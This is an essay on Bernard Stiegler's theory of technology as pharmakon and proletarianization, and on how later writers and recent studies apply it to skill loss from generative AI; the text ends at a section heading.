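# Bernard Stiegler's philosophy of technology and the dangers of AI

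## What does Stiegler mean by calling technology a pharmakon?

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) came to sum up his theory of technology in the Greek word *pharmakon*, a drug that is both remedy and poison. On this theory, an AI system that does exactly what its users ask can still harm them, because they lose the knowledge it replaces and, with it, some of their ability to take care of themselves and one another. Much of the field of AI safety focuses on a different danger, that a very capable system might pursue goals other than those its makers or users intend. Alignment is the effort to prevent this. Whether AI's main danger is lost human knowledge or wrong goals depends partly on whether Stiegler's theory is sound.

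Stiegler dropped out of school, ran a jazz bar in Toulouse, and studied philosophy by correspondence while serving five years in prison for armed robbery (1978–1983). He took his doctorate under Jacques Derrida in 1993 and later directed IRCAM, the Paris institute for research in music and acoustics. His main theoretical work is *Technics and Time*, published in French in three volumes between 1994 and 2001. *Automatic Society* (French 2015, English 2016) applies the theory to digital automation, and *The Age of Disruption* (French 2016, English 2019) applies it to the speed at which digital technology unsettles societies.

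### Humans and their tools

*Technics and Time* uses "technics" to mean all tools, techniques and recording media, from flint to computers. Stiegler argued that philosophers since Plato had repressed the subject and so overlooked something on which thinking depends. He began from a myth in Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*. The Titan Epimetheus hands out powers such as speed, fur and claws to the animals, then finds that he has forgotten humans and has nothing left for them. His brother Prometheus tries to repair the mistake by stealing fire and technical skill from the gods.

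In *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019*, Stiegler (2020) drew from the story that mortals have no quality of their own and are therefore "capable of anything, of the worst and of the best". The sequel mattered to him as much as the theft of fire. Mortals start to destroy themselves with their new skills, so Zeus sends Hermes to bring them a sense of justice and a sense of shame. Hermes gives them the ability to make laws, which they must then keep interpreting, but he gives them no ready-made laws, and nobody in the myth receives instructions for the right use of fire.

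Stiegler took the prehistoric counterpart of the myth from the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who described human evolution as a process of exteriorization, in which early humans put skills and, later, memories into objects outside the body. Stiegler later called this exosomatization, a term he took from the mathematical biologist Alfred Lotka, as his translator Ross (2021) explains in *Psychopolitical Anaphylaxis*. Hand, brain and tool evolved together, each shaping the others, so there was no finished human being who then invented tools. Tools also shape people within a single life. Lindberg (2024), in *Bernard Stiegler's Love of Music*, points out that the piano has formed the hands, memory and judgement a pianist plays with, even though she seems to use it to express something already inside her.

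If that is right, humans have a kind of memory that other animals lack. Genes carry the memory of the species, and the nervous system carries what an individual has learned, which dies with them. In *Organology of Dreams and Archi-Cinema*, Stiegler (2014) added a third kind, memory held in artefacts, through which people inherit experience they never had.

### A melody heard twice

Stiegler wanted to show that artefacts affect how people perceive, and don't only store information for later use. To do this, he drew on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as people live it).

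In lectures of 1905, Husserl asked how anyone can hear a melody when only one note sounds at a time. He answered that consciousness holds on to the notes that have just passed, so the present note is heard as part of a tune. He called this primary retention. Remembering the tune the next day is secondary retention. Both come with expectations, or protentions. For example, a listener raised on Western music expects a melody in C major to end on a C chord. Husserl treated primary retention as part of perception, and secondary retention as part of memory and imagination. According to *Passing, Swirling, Spinning* (Crogan, 2013), he built an "impermeable wall" between the moment before a melody begins and its first note.

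Suppose someone hears a melody at a concert and later plays a recording of that performance. The sounds are the same, but the listener now hears an inner voice they had missed, or waits for a turn in the tune that surprised them the first time. The difference must come from the listener. Their memory of the first hearing now selects what they pick out of the melody, so memory takes part in perception from the first note.

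Nobody could have made this comparison cleanly before the phonograph of 1877. A score or an instrument lets musicians play a piece again, but Lindberg (2024) notes in *Blockbusters and the Art House Cinema of Consciousness* that only a recording preserves exactly the same temporal object. Recordings, like writing and databases, are examples of what Stiegler called tertiary retention, or memory held in an object.

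The example shows that past experience shapes hearing, which few psychologists would dispute. The stronger thesis, that objects help to constitute consciousness, depends on a further premise, that the memories selecting what we hear come largely from scores, records, books and other inherited things. This is plausible for a musical ear. Stiegler generalized it to all thinking and wrote the result as a formula, A = R3 (R/P), in which attention (A) is an arrangement of retentions (R) and protentions (P) that tertiary retention (R3) makes possible. The formula means that a change in a society's recording media will change how its members pay attention, and it isn't intended for calculation.

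The change can go either way, even with the same record. Stiegler wrote that some repetitions set off habits and stereotypes, and the piece grows weaker each time until the listener hardly hears it, while others bring out something new at every playing.

Stiegler uses the term grammatization for breaking a continuous activity into separate units that can be recorded and reproduced. He borrowed the word from Sylvain Auroux, a historian of the language sciences, who had used it for the way alphabetic writing breaks up speech, and extended it to all human movement and behaviour. A machine tool reproduces a worker's gestures, photography and phonography reproduce perception, and he thought that big data and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, reproduce the analytical part of understanding. On this view, AI is a late stage of a process that includes the alphabet, and questions people once asked about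 writing also apply to AI.

### Where Stiegler leaves Heidegger

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger had already argued that human existence is always involved with equipment, and that people are not minds who happen to own tools. People mostly notice equipment when it breaks. But on Ross's reading, Heidegger ultimately denied that artefacts give access to the true character of time. Stiegler thought they give the only access, because without them nobody would have a past longer than their own life. He also thought "equipment" too narrow a word, because it suits an ordinary hammer, which serves a purpose fixed beforehand, better than a piano, whose player discovers what she is trying to do by playing.

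In Heidegger's later work, the essence of modern technology is "enframing" (*Gestell*), a way of revealing the world in which everything appears as stock to be ordered and used. A river appears as a supply of power and a forest as a supply of timber. Enframing is not itself a machine, so better machines would not end it. Stiegler kept the term but tied it to specific historical developments, the steam engine and the first automated machinery, and criticized Heidegger for focusing on cybernetics and ignoring the engine that burns fuel. This difference matters in practice because, if the trouble lies in how particular machines, bodies and institutions fit together, people can try to fit them together differently.

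### From Plato's drug to Stiegler's

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the classical text on this question, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers a king the invention of writing as a *pharmakon* for memory. The king replies that writing will weaken memory instead, because people will rely on marks outside themselves and stop exercising their own memory. Stiegler accepted this objection but added that writing also lets a reader go back over a chain of reasoning word by word and check it. He believed Greek geometry owed its strict proofs to this. Exteriorization can weaken memory, but without it people would have little knowledge to remember.

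Derrida made the word *pharmakon* famous in his essay "Plato's Pharmacy". Plato hoped that living dialogue could avoid the dangers of writing. Derrida argued that speech is never that pure and that no one can escape the ambiguity. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein (2024), in *Bernard Stiegler*, asked Stiegler about his debt to Derrida in June 2020, about six weeks before his death. Stiegler called the essay magnificent but insufficient. He said that Derrida had nothing positive to say about the pharmakon, and that "the decisive question is how to transform a poison into a remedy."

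Stiegler said he had not begun from Derrida's essay. The term "pharmakon" became central only after 2000, during his time at IRCAM, when he was looking for a common language in which musicians, engineers and biologists could discuss instruments. He first called the result "general organology". It is the study of three kinds of organ together (bodily organs, artificial organs and social organizations) and of how toxic a technology is in a given setting. He remarked that a water technology that serves an industrial society well can destroy an economy in India. He later decided that "pharmakon" expressed the idea more clearly.

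Stiegler told Heidenreich and Weber-Stein that "tool" refers to an object, while "pharmakon" refers to a relationship. Anything can be a pharmakon, including a spouse or a theory. Marx's theory, for example, can help readers find their way through the world, but the same text becomes toxic when they turn it into an ideology.

Stiegler's theory allows for remedies, but his books seldom describe them. He insisted that audiovisual media could also free people, but Lindberg observes that he wrote far more about the damage they do, and that he gave no concrete examples of emancipatory contemporary cinema apart from a few art-house films.

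### Adoption, adaptation and care

Stiegler calls a good relationship with a technology adoption and a bad one adaptation. People adopt a technology when they learn it well enough to give it a place in their lives, and they adapt to it when they rearrange their lives around it. An experienced person can adopt morphine, taking it as a painkiller for a short time at the right dose, while an inexperienced person adapts to it and may become addicted. Adoption takes time, which is why Stiegler worried so much about speed. Alcohol took centuries to spread through America, he said, while smartphones spread within a few years, and each addictive app gives way to the next before anyone has understood it.

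Heidenreich and Weber-Stein objected that the two are often hard to tell apart. Stiegler agreed, calling telling them apart "an extremely tricky art" and comparing it to casuistry, the Jesuit practice of settling moral questions case by case. Aristotle's practical wisdom was close to what he meant, but Aristotle could assume that nature supplies the right ends, "whereas we have to invent them."

Stiegler used the word "care" for the practices in which people exercise this art, limiting a technology's harm and making it serve their lives. Care is practical knowledge, and theory matters to it only insofar as it helps the practice. One of his models was the mother described by the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott. A small child needs an attachment to a teddy bear that resembles addiction, and a "good enough" mother allows the attachment and recognizes when to end it. His other model was Alcoholics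 Anonymous, where drinkers stop drinking by helping others to stop, and so turn a bad experience into competence. He claimed that the group was four times as successful as hospitals, but gave no source for the figure. In both cases the knowledge belongs to people who live close to the problem. He thought individuals could not practise digital pharmacology alone, and he distrusted programmes imposed from above.

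### Heroin and caffeine

Stiegler's interviewers doubted that the danger of a pharmakon depends entirely on people's relationship to it. People can misuse both caffeine and heroin, they said, but surely something in the substance itself makes one more dangerous than the other. They also compared the mass use of khat in Somalia with chamber music in nineteenth-century Austria.

Stiegler insisted that "no pharmakon is bad per se", not even the atomic bomb. In his view, toxicity depends on the situation, including the dose and the moment, so there can be no ontology of pharmaka that sorts them into good and bad by their nature. He claimed that even heroin had served a purpose, since bebop would not have been possible without it.

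This is a weak answer. That Charlie Parker used heroin and made great music does not show that the heroin helped. More importantly, the interviewers had not said that heroin is bad in every use. Their point holds even if heroin is merely much harder to use well, because the margin between a useful and a ruinous dose is narrower, the dependence is stronger, and mistakes do more harm. These are facts about how the substance acts in the human body, and Stiegler relied on similar facts himself. His morphine example depends on dose and duration, and a little later in the interview he explained that heroin addiction destroys the brain's capacity to produce its own substances. He also listed what makes digital technology different from earlier pharmaka, including its degree of automation, which is a property of the machines.

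A more defensible version of his view is that nothing is poison in all circumstances, but some things take much more knowledge to use safely than others. This rules out a blanket verdict on "technology" or "AI". It also means that design matters, and that users cannot be expected to make up for every bad design with greater skill.

### Can anyone measure it?

Stiegler refused to classify things as remedies or poisons, but he told his interviewers that knowledge can be used to tell remedy from poison. He meant expert knowledge, such as that of a doctor who tells people to avoid something. He also meant *savoir* in the broad French sense, which includes knowing how to cook or bring up children. In what he called more scientific terms, he said that toxicity is entropy and that knowledge produces negentropy. By this standard, whether a use of technology is good or bad depends on whether it increases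 or reduces complexity.

In physics, entropy is a quantity with units. Ludwig Boltzmann's account of it leads to the formula S = k log W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that give the same large-scale state and k is a constant. A gas left to itself tends towards the states with the most arrangements, so differences in temperature level out. Living things delay this levelling by taking in energy from outside. As Ross stresses, maintaining this local order creates more disorder elsewhere, so even a person learning the piano increases the entropy of the universe.

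To apply the formula to someone's relationship with a phone, one would have to say what the system is, what states it can be in and how probable each is. Stiegler did not specify any of these, and he qualified his statement that the addicted brain has more entropy with the phrase "if I can put it this way".

The nearest usable measure of what Stiegler calls entropy is Claude Shannon's entropy for messages, but it moves in the opposite direction. It is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible messages, and it rises with variety. If a thousand students who would each have written a different essay all hand in the same one, Shannon's entropy for the set falls from about ten bits to zero. Stiegler would have called the same change an increase in entropy, because in Nanjing he described negentropy as organization "based on increasing diversity". He had in mind the cooling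 gas, in which differences disappear. The gas is a good picture of what standardization does to a culture, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the effect.

Stiegler partly acknowledged this by coining a separate word, "neganthropy", for the human case. Ross goes further, saying that the human tendency to produce the improbable probably can't be reduced to mathematical laws. He thinks mathematics might help explain its past but could not describe its future. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it can no longer claim that the criterion is a measurement. Stiegler uses entropy literally when he writes about combustion and the destruction of the biosphere, but as a metaphor when he judges phones, heroin or social networks.

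The objection that Stiegler's pharmacology has no test is therefore fair when the proposed test is entropy. Knowledge is a better test, but it is circular if the only evidence that people had knowledge of a technology is that it did them good. Their knowledge has to be checked separately, by finding out what they can do, explain or judge for themselves, with the device and without it.

Stiegler's own use of Google Translate illustrates this. He spoke no Chinese, and the program let him communicate with people he couldn't otherwise have reached, though he said it flattened nuances and depersonalized the message. He had no Chinese to lose, but a student who gives up learning the language because the program is good enough does lose something, and the loss would show up in a language exam.

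## How does automation take away knowledge?

A student who relies on Google Translate for her Chinese hands a skill to a machine and learns nothing in return, which Stiegler called proletarianization. He did not object to putting knowledge into external forms, or exteriorization, because he believed all knowledge depends on it. People who read a written proof take its reasoning back into their own heads, but in proletarianization nobody takes the knowledge back in. *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society* describes proletarianization as exteriorization "without the need for reinternalizing what has been exteriorized", and Stiegler thought that removing this need was its purpose.

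Stiegler took the term "proletarianization" from Marx, for whom proletarians are people who own no means of production and must sell their labour. Dillet (2017), in *Proletarianization, Deproletarianization, and the Rise of the Amateur*, explains that Stiegler redefined it as a loss of knowledge rather than property, and used it for a condition rather than a class. One starting point was Marx's "Fragment on Machines", part of the *Grundrisse* notebooks of 1857–58, which contrasts the craftsman, who uses a tool with his own skill, with the factory hand, who watches over a machine that does the skilled work for him. The philosopher Gilbert Simondon concluded that alienation depends on how people relate to machines, so the rich can suffer from it too. Stiegler agreed, and by his definition a well-paid analyst who cannot check her software's results is more proletarian than a poor but skilled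 cabinetmaker.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Stiegler divided the history of this loss into three stages. In the nineteenth century, machines took over the skills of manual workers (*savoir-faire*). In the twentieth, mass media and marketing weakened people's knowledge of how to live (*savoir-vivre*), which includes hospitality, neighbourliness and bringing up children. Now computers are taking over theoretical knowledge, the ability to explain things and deliberate about them. *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism* (Manche, 2021) points out that the stages are cumulative, so the same person can suffer all three losses.

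The loss of manual skill is the easiest to check, because the weaver's skill passed into an identifiable machine, the loom. The loss of *savoir-vivre* fits the definition less well, because customs such as hospitality have not passed into a machine in the same way. In *General Introduction*, which opens a collective book on work and climate, Stiegler, Vignola and Azar blame marketing and user manuals for replacing customs with standard instructions. Dillet adds planned obsolescence. When a phone lasts two years, its owner has to adapt to a new one before forming settled habits around the old one. These are plausible ways for customs to die out.

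Dillet worries that the concept of proletarianization has grown too broad. Stiegler even called Plato the first thinker of it. Used this broadly, the term equates forgetting how to spell because of a word processor with a central banker's failure to understand finance. Dillet wants separate diagnoses for particular times and places, partly because people may not act if too many things seem to be going wrong.

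### Anderson and Greenspan

When discussing the loss of theoretical knowledge, Stiegler often returned to "The End of Theory", a June 2008 magazine essay by Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*. Anderson argued that very large datasets were making the scientific method obsolete. With enough data, he claimed, correlations could predict what people would do next, so nobody would need a theory of why they do it.

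Stiegler thought that treating correlations as enough abolished the difference between fact and law. A judge knows that the law sets a standard the world will never fully meet. Mathematicians and philosophers also reason from principles that go beyond the facts. If correlations are enough, there are no principles left to judge the facts by. Still, Anderson's essay is weak evidence for a historical stage. It shows that an influential editor thought theory was dispensable, but not that scientists had lost it.

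Four months later, Stiegler discussed a better example in a debate with the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy at a Paris seminar, published as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016). Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, testified at a congressional hearing on 23 October 2008, during the financial crisis. In Stiegler's retelling, Greenspan admitted that he had believed economists who said that rational calculation could be automated, and that their models rested on only twenty years of data.

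On Stiegler's theory, the financial industry lost knowledge when banks put part of the skill of judging risk into models. Once the models set the prices, people in the industry had less reason to exercise their own judgement, and fewer of them could tell when a model was wrong. When events occurred that were unlike anything in the twenty years of data, those in charge had no other way to estimate the danger. Stiegler concluded that automation had proletarianized Greenspan himself. He remarked that Greenspan's excuse "does not seem totally wrong or deceitful", because only algorithms could still calculate the risks. *Author Spotlight*, an essay on *The Age of Disruption* for readers of the journal *Management Learning*, quotes this remark and calls the excuse both genuine and insincere.

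The example supports Stiegler's argument less clearly than he suggested. People can only lose knowledge they once had, and it is doubtful that anyone had ever understood securities as complicated as those of 2008. Greenspan also explained in ordinary language that the main flaw was data covering too short a period. A statistician could have raised the same objection in 2005, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve could have acted on it. Stiegler blamed the "dogmas" that Greenspan had applied, which suggests bad theory more than a lack of theory. The case does support the narrower claim that automated systems allow people in authority to stop checking, and make it hard to say afterwards who decided.

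### Acting before people reflect

Most people affected by automated decisions have far less power to object than Greenspan had. To describe their situation, Stiegler relied on *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013). Its term "algorithmic governmentality" adapts Michel Foucault's word for how authorities steer conduct. It means steering behaviour through automated profiling and prediction instead of rules people can discuss. Rouvroy and Berns divided the process into three steps, which merge in practice.

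The process begins with data collection, which happens by default and often before anyone knows what the data will be for. A purchase, a journey or the use of a word is recorded as a signal without its context. People give up these traces easily because each one means so little.

Software then searches the data for correlations. In traditional statistics, a researcher proposed a hypothesis and tested it, but here the hypotheses come from the data. Rouvroy and Berns objected to correlations only when people forgot to ask whether they reflected a cause, or whether acting on them would help make them true.

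Finally, a company or government matches a person to a profile and acts on the resulting prediction. It often changes the person's surroundings so that disobedience becomes unlikely and nobody has to forbid it.

Rouvroy and Berns give the example of a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa and finds a price of 180 euros. She searches elsewhere, returns half an hour later and finds that the price has risen to 230, because the airline's site has classed her as a captive customer. On another computer it would still be 180. The increase alarms her into buying at once, by reflex, before she has worked out what she wants. Rouvroy and Berns did not name the airline or document the case, so it is best read as an illustration.

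At the seminar, Rouvroy gave the weightier example of software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. A judge can ignore the estimate, but one who releases a prisoner against the software's recommendation takes personal responsibility for any new crime. This example fits Stiegler's theory better than Greenspan's models do, because judges have long had the skill to make such estimates themselves, and the software gives them a reason to stop using that skill. Rouvroy also compared profiles with laws. Someone who breaks a law can contest it in court, where lawyers have to interpret it, but if a profile is used to prevent the act, the court has nothing to interpret.

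Stiegler accepted most of this analysis. According to Crogan (2019), in *Bernard Stiegler on algorithmic governmentality*, the disagreement was over whether the analysis describes a new "regime of truth", Foucault's phrase for the procedures a society uses to establish what it takes as true. Stiegler doubted that it did, but by the time of the seminar Rouvroy also had doubts, and spoke instead of a crisis of such regimes.

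Stiegler and Rouvroy differed more over where criticism could come from. *Proletarianisation isn't working*, a review of *Automatic Society*, contrasts Stiegler's belief in critique with a tendency in Rouvroy and Berns to treat its defeat as a "done deal". This reading is too strong, since even the title of their paper mentions prospects for emancipation. Rouvroy looked for resistance in what escapes digitization, such as bodily suffering or plans that people in the past never carried out. Stiegler replied that everything can be digitized, but not everything can be reduced to calculation. In Kant's terms, he thought computers could take over the understanding, which analyses, but not reason, which decides.

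Stiegler opposed any ban on big data and wanted tools that left room for interpretation and disautomatization. He had worked on such tools with the French National Library decades earlier. He also expected the existing system to destroy itself, arguing that if companies make money from language in ways that wear down its diversity, they will eventually have nothing left to exploit.

### Four million times faster than nerves

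Stiegler also claimed that digital systems operate "four million times more quickly" than the human nervous system. He got the figure by comparing the speed of a digital signal, about 200,000 kilometres per second, with that of a nerve impulse. The arithmetic is right for an impulse travelling at 50 metres per second, which is within the normal range.

But these are the speeds at which signals travel, not the speeds at which computers or people think. At those speeds, a signal takes about 29 milliseconds to go from Paris to New York, while a nerve impulse crosses fifteen centimetres of brain in 3 milliseconds. How long a computer or a person takes to do a task depends on how far the signals have to go, how many steps the task needs and how many of them can happen at once. Stiegler's argument needs only the more modest claim that automated systems often act before people have had time to reflect,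 and in the example of the flight to Pisa, a second is fast enough for that.

### No common future

*The Age of Disruption* is about a slower race, between technology and whole societies. Stiegler had long held that a major technical change first suspends existing habits and institutions, and that people then develop new ones suited to it. Together these two phases make an epoch. Stiegler called this idea the "doubly epokhal redoubling", and Hörl's *Im Epochenlosen* treats it as the core of Stiegler's thinking about technology.

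In disruption, the second phase never comes. According to an essay from Biennale Warszawa, "disruption" once meant a violent and unwelcome break, but became a term of praise in business schools and Silicon Valley in the 1990s, especially through Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation. Stiegler made it a critical term again. *Societies of Disindividuated Hyper-Control* (Erkan, 2019) quotes his claim that disruption "moves quicker than any will, whether individual or collective".

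Stiegler called the result an "absence of epoch". People who share an epoch also share expectations, such as learning a trade or raising a family, and these give them reasons to learn and to plan together. He thought that without a common future to expect, people lose both the habit of deliberating and the will to do it. This is the noetic crisis, or crisis of thought. *Author Spotlight* observes that universities could help people think disruption through, but that disruption is making universities obsolete too.

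Stiegler relies most on Florian, a fifteen-year-old who said that his generation no longer dreamed of having children or ideals because "we will be the last generation, or one of the last". Bilmes (2019), in *Daring to Hope for the Improbable*, calls these words the leitmotif of Stiegler's book. They are moving, but they were published in 2006, a year before the first iPhone. Florian also speaks of the end of the human line, which sounds more like dread of a catastrophe than an effect of software. His words are evidence that some young people despaired, but they don't show why.

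Stiegler linked the same crisis to terrorism and to men such as Andreas Lubitz, the pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015. *Author Spotlight* objects that nearly all his examples of destructive madness are men and that he never asks why. This weakens his explanation, because disruption also affects women and so cannot by itself account for violence that comes mostly from men.

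### Paying people to know things

Stiegler was trying out a practical solution in the northern suburbs of Paris, although Bilmes finds none in *The Age of Disruption*. The solution rests on a distinction between work and employment. Work is any activity through which people cultivate knowledge, whether or not they are paid for it. Employment is a salaried job, which in an automated economy often requires little knowledge and destroys what knowledge there was. A mother who learns how to raise a child among touchscreens is working. An interview by Kyrou (2015) presents Stiegler as a philosopher who thinks the inevitable decline of employment may be good news.

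Stiegler wanted to use the gains from automation to pay a contributive income. He modeled it on the French scheme, dating from 1936, that supports performers and film crews between engagements, while they rehearse, train and prepare. His plan would pay people in general to develop their abilities, on condition that they periodically used them in projects of value to society. He wanted to organize this work like free software, whose programmers share what they learn.

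This condition distinguishes the plan from a basic income. The philosopher André Gorz, whose ideas Stiegler drew on, came to think that such an income had to be unconditional, because any obligation would turn free activity into another commodity. Stiegler feared that people with free time and no obligation would spend it as consumers. Manche asks what would happen to those who can't become the flexible, self-improving people Stiegler's scheme requires. Stiegler also proposed a minimum unconditional income for them, but he never made clear how anyone would enforce the duty to contribute. Somebody would also have to decide which activities count as knowledge, and people would soon learn to satisfy the assessors.

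The trial began in 2016 in Plaine Commune, a poor district of nearly half a million people in Seine-Saint-Denis. Stiegler's research institute planned it as a ten-year experiment, and he died less than halfway through. By the end of 2019 it had a clinic where parents and researchers worked on children's use of screens, and designs for local institutes to manage the contributory economy. Manche's 2021 account describes training in digital skills, new online platforms, and research posts partly funded by the telecoms company Orange and the software firm Dassault Systèmes. She reports no payments of the income itself. In her view, the early steps mainly made residents employable and the district attractive to investors, although the project was meant to free work from employment. On this record, the trial produced some local research but did not test the central proposal.

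### Profit and class

Manche's larger complaint is that Stiegler took proletarianization to be the problem and was willing to work with capitalism to cure it. He dated the Industrial Revolution from James Watt's encounter with the entrepreneur Matthew Boulton. She answers that an invention and an investor do not explain why steam replaced water power, and that the supply of cheap labour was decisive. Hutnyk, in *Proletarianisation*, likewise wants to tie the word back to class consciousness and struggle. If everyone is a proletarian, including the former head of the Federal Reserve, the word does little to distinguish those who gain from those who lose.

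Manche also draws on the historian of ideas Matteo Pasquinelli, who found in the work of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century computing pioneer, the principle that a new machine imitates and replaces an existing division of labour. On this account, employers first split a craft into simple tasks so that they can assign them to cheaper workers. Much of the craftsman's knowledge is lost in this step, before the machine is introduced, and the simple tasks are then easy to mechanize.

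This is a serious correction to Stiegler's history, but it does not refute his concept. If the workers bought the factory and kept the same machines and the same division of tasks, they would own everything and still not know how to make the product. Ownership and knowledge are separable, as he said. The Marxists add an explanation of why people so seldom relearn what they hand over. Learning takes paid time, and an employer who has just saved money on skill has little reason to pay for it again.

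### The jobs that did not disappear

In *Automatic Society, Volume 1*, Stiegler (2016) also gave a more urgent reason for his plan. In July 2014, the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* published a forecast that six countries, including France, Britain and the United States, might lose 43 to 50% of their jobs within ten to fifteen years. Stiegler inferred that wages, and with them purchasing power, would collapse unless societies found another way to distribute income.

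The Brussels think tank Bruegel published similar percentages the same month in its *Chart of the Week* (2014), but they refer to the share of workers whom technology would significantly affect over the coming decades. Bruegel had applied to Europe the estimates of Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who in 2013 judged 47% of American jobs susceptible to automation. An employer may still keep a worker whose job a computer could do, because the machine is too expensive or because other tasks remain. Manche adds that automation often raises employment, because it lowers prices and so increases demand. Employment in the car industry grew after General Motors installed its first robot in 1961.

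At least one of her own forecasts was no better. She thought self-driving vehicles were very unlikely within our lifetimes, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

The ten years ended in 2024, and none of the six countries had lost close to half its jobs. The forecast could still come true by 2029, but only if employment suddenly collapsed. Without mass unemployment, the contributive income loses its most urgent justification, though not the one that mattered most to Stiegler. In many occupations, beginners learn by doing the simpler tasks under experienced colleagues. If firms give those tasks to software and hire fewer beginners, an occupation can lose knowledge while total employment hardly changes.

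## Do people lose knowledge when they use AI?

Stiegler died in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so others have had to work out what his theory implies for it. Anne Alombert, a philosopher at Université Paris 8 who wrote a book with him in his last years, has done this most fully. Her book *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity") came out in 2025. Citéphilo's *La bêtise artificielle* (2025), the announcement of a lecture on the book, summarizes its thesis as the claim that machines that simulate writing, speaking and creating proletarianize those abilities.

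The stupidity in the title refers to people, not machines. In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), a published conversation, Alombert says that asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She uses "stupidity" to mean that people lose some of their mental abilities, while bland text and images make anything worth reading hard to find. She calls this "a collective loss of meaning" and not a defect in anyone's intellect.

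### Handing over expression

Alombert starts from Plato's worry that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory. She thinks chatbots take over expression as well. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (February 2025), she argues that expression exercises memory, because people speak from what they have lived through, and imagination, because they have to picture a reader. No two people have the same experiences or desires, so each writes differently. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a letter of condolence does none of this, and Alombert expects people who do so every time to lose the ability to write one. In *Pharmacologie de l'« intelligence artificielle »* (2025), she calls this loss a proletarianization of expression.

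Typewriters and word processors automated parts of writing, but somebody still had to decide what to say. Alombert thinks generative AI goes further because programs can now produce a text without anyone interpreting anything. One program writes a prompt, another turns it into a text, and a third uses that text as its prompt. Her example is a large machine-learning conference in 2026 that received so many papers, many of them AI-generated, that it didn't have enough reviewers. The organizers used AI to help with the reviewing, and some researchers got back reviews quoting sentences that weren't in their papers.

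Her remaining worry is that AI makes culture more uniform. Philippe Lemoine, who took part in the conversation, asked how predicting the next word differs from predicting a thunderstorm. Alombert answered that a weather forecast doesn't produce the storm, whereas autocomplete produces the sentence it predicted whenever the writer accepts it. If millions of people accept its suggestions, their language drifts towards the average. The next models then train on the generated text, which makes the drift worse. She believes sciences, arts, cookery and even football develop through unlikely inventions, so a culture that filters these out will stop developing.

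Alombert's claim that language models systematically eliminate original expressions is too strong. A model can produce an unlikely text from likely words, because each word is likely only given everything before it, including the request. A strange request can therefore lead to a text unlike any in its training data. Experiments support the worry better than her account of probability does. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that generative AI enhanced individual creativity but reduced the diversity of what people produced collectively. If so, the loss will be hard to notice, because each writer has reason to be pleased with their own result.

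In *Proletarianization of the Mind*, Nony (2024) describes a loss that occurs before anyone delegates a task. People used to make records on purpose, such as notes they could find later. Now an app records a user's sleep or movements for other machines to analyse, before she has noticed anything herself. Nony calls this "preemption".

Ross's *Too Soon / Too Late* (2023) focuses more on what machine memory lacks. ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question because its programmers built in a randomizer, but randomness doesn't explain why Stiegler's listener hears the same record differently the second time. For Ross, human remembering always involves reinterpreting, and no current AI does anything like it. The philosophers Catherine Malabou and Yuk Hui, whose views he discusses, see more in the new programs than he does. Even if they are right, Ross's account helps explain what people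 give up when they read a summary instead of a book. They get the information but don't spend the hours with the book that might have changed how they think.

### What happens when the chatbot disappears

These arguments imply that people who hand a task to AI are later worse at doing it alone. Researchers can test this, but the arguments themselves don't establish that anyone has lost knowledge.

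Alombert cites a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, which looked at the brain activity of people writing essays with ChatGPT. On her account, regions involved in integrating meaning and generating ideas were no longer active in these users, who then found it much harder to write alone than people who had kept practising. She concedes that the study may not be representative, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) lists it among studies with small samples. Lower brain activity while using ChatGPT also does not show that people have lost the ability to write without it, just as someone who uses her leg muscles less in a lift may still be able to climb the stairs. The later difficulty in writing is more relevant evidence.

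Liu and colleagues ran three larger randomized trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through twelve fraction problems, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had been given the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

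Liu and colleagues pointed out a flaw in their first trial. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not from the AI group, where the AI had supplied the answers. In the second trial, they tested everyone beforehand and based exclusions on that test. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%), and those who had used AI again skipped more.

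The effect is real but, for fractions, probably small. It probably reflects a loss of practice and patience more than of knowledge, since nobody forgets how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had practised on harder and harder problems while many in the AI group copied answers. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people used to instant solutions had little reason to struggle. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work starts to feel slow compared with using AI.

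This still fits Stiegler's theory, since a skill also dies out when beginners no longer learn it. Ke and colleagues (2026), writing about medical education, call this "never-skilling".

Some evidence covers longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that were more and less susceptible to AI, and supervised and unsupervised work, and concludes that generative AI reduced both study time and learning. Because students were not assigned to use AI, this evidence is less secure than a randomized trial, but it comes from real study. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomized trial by André Barcaui (2025), which found that undergraduates did worse after AI-assisted coursework and that the effect lasted.

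### Doctors, programmers and null results

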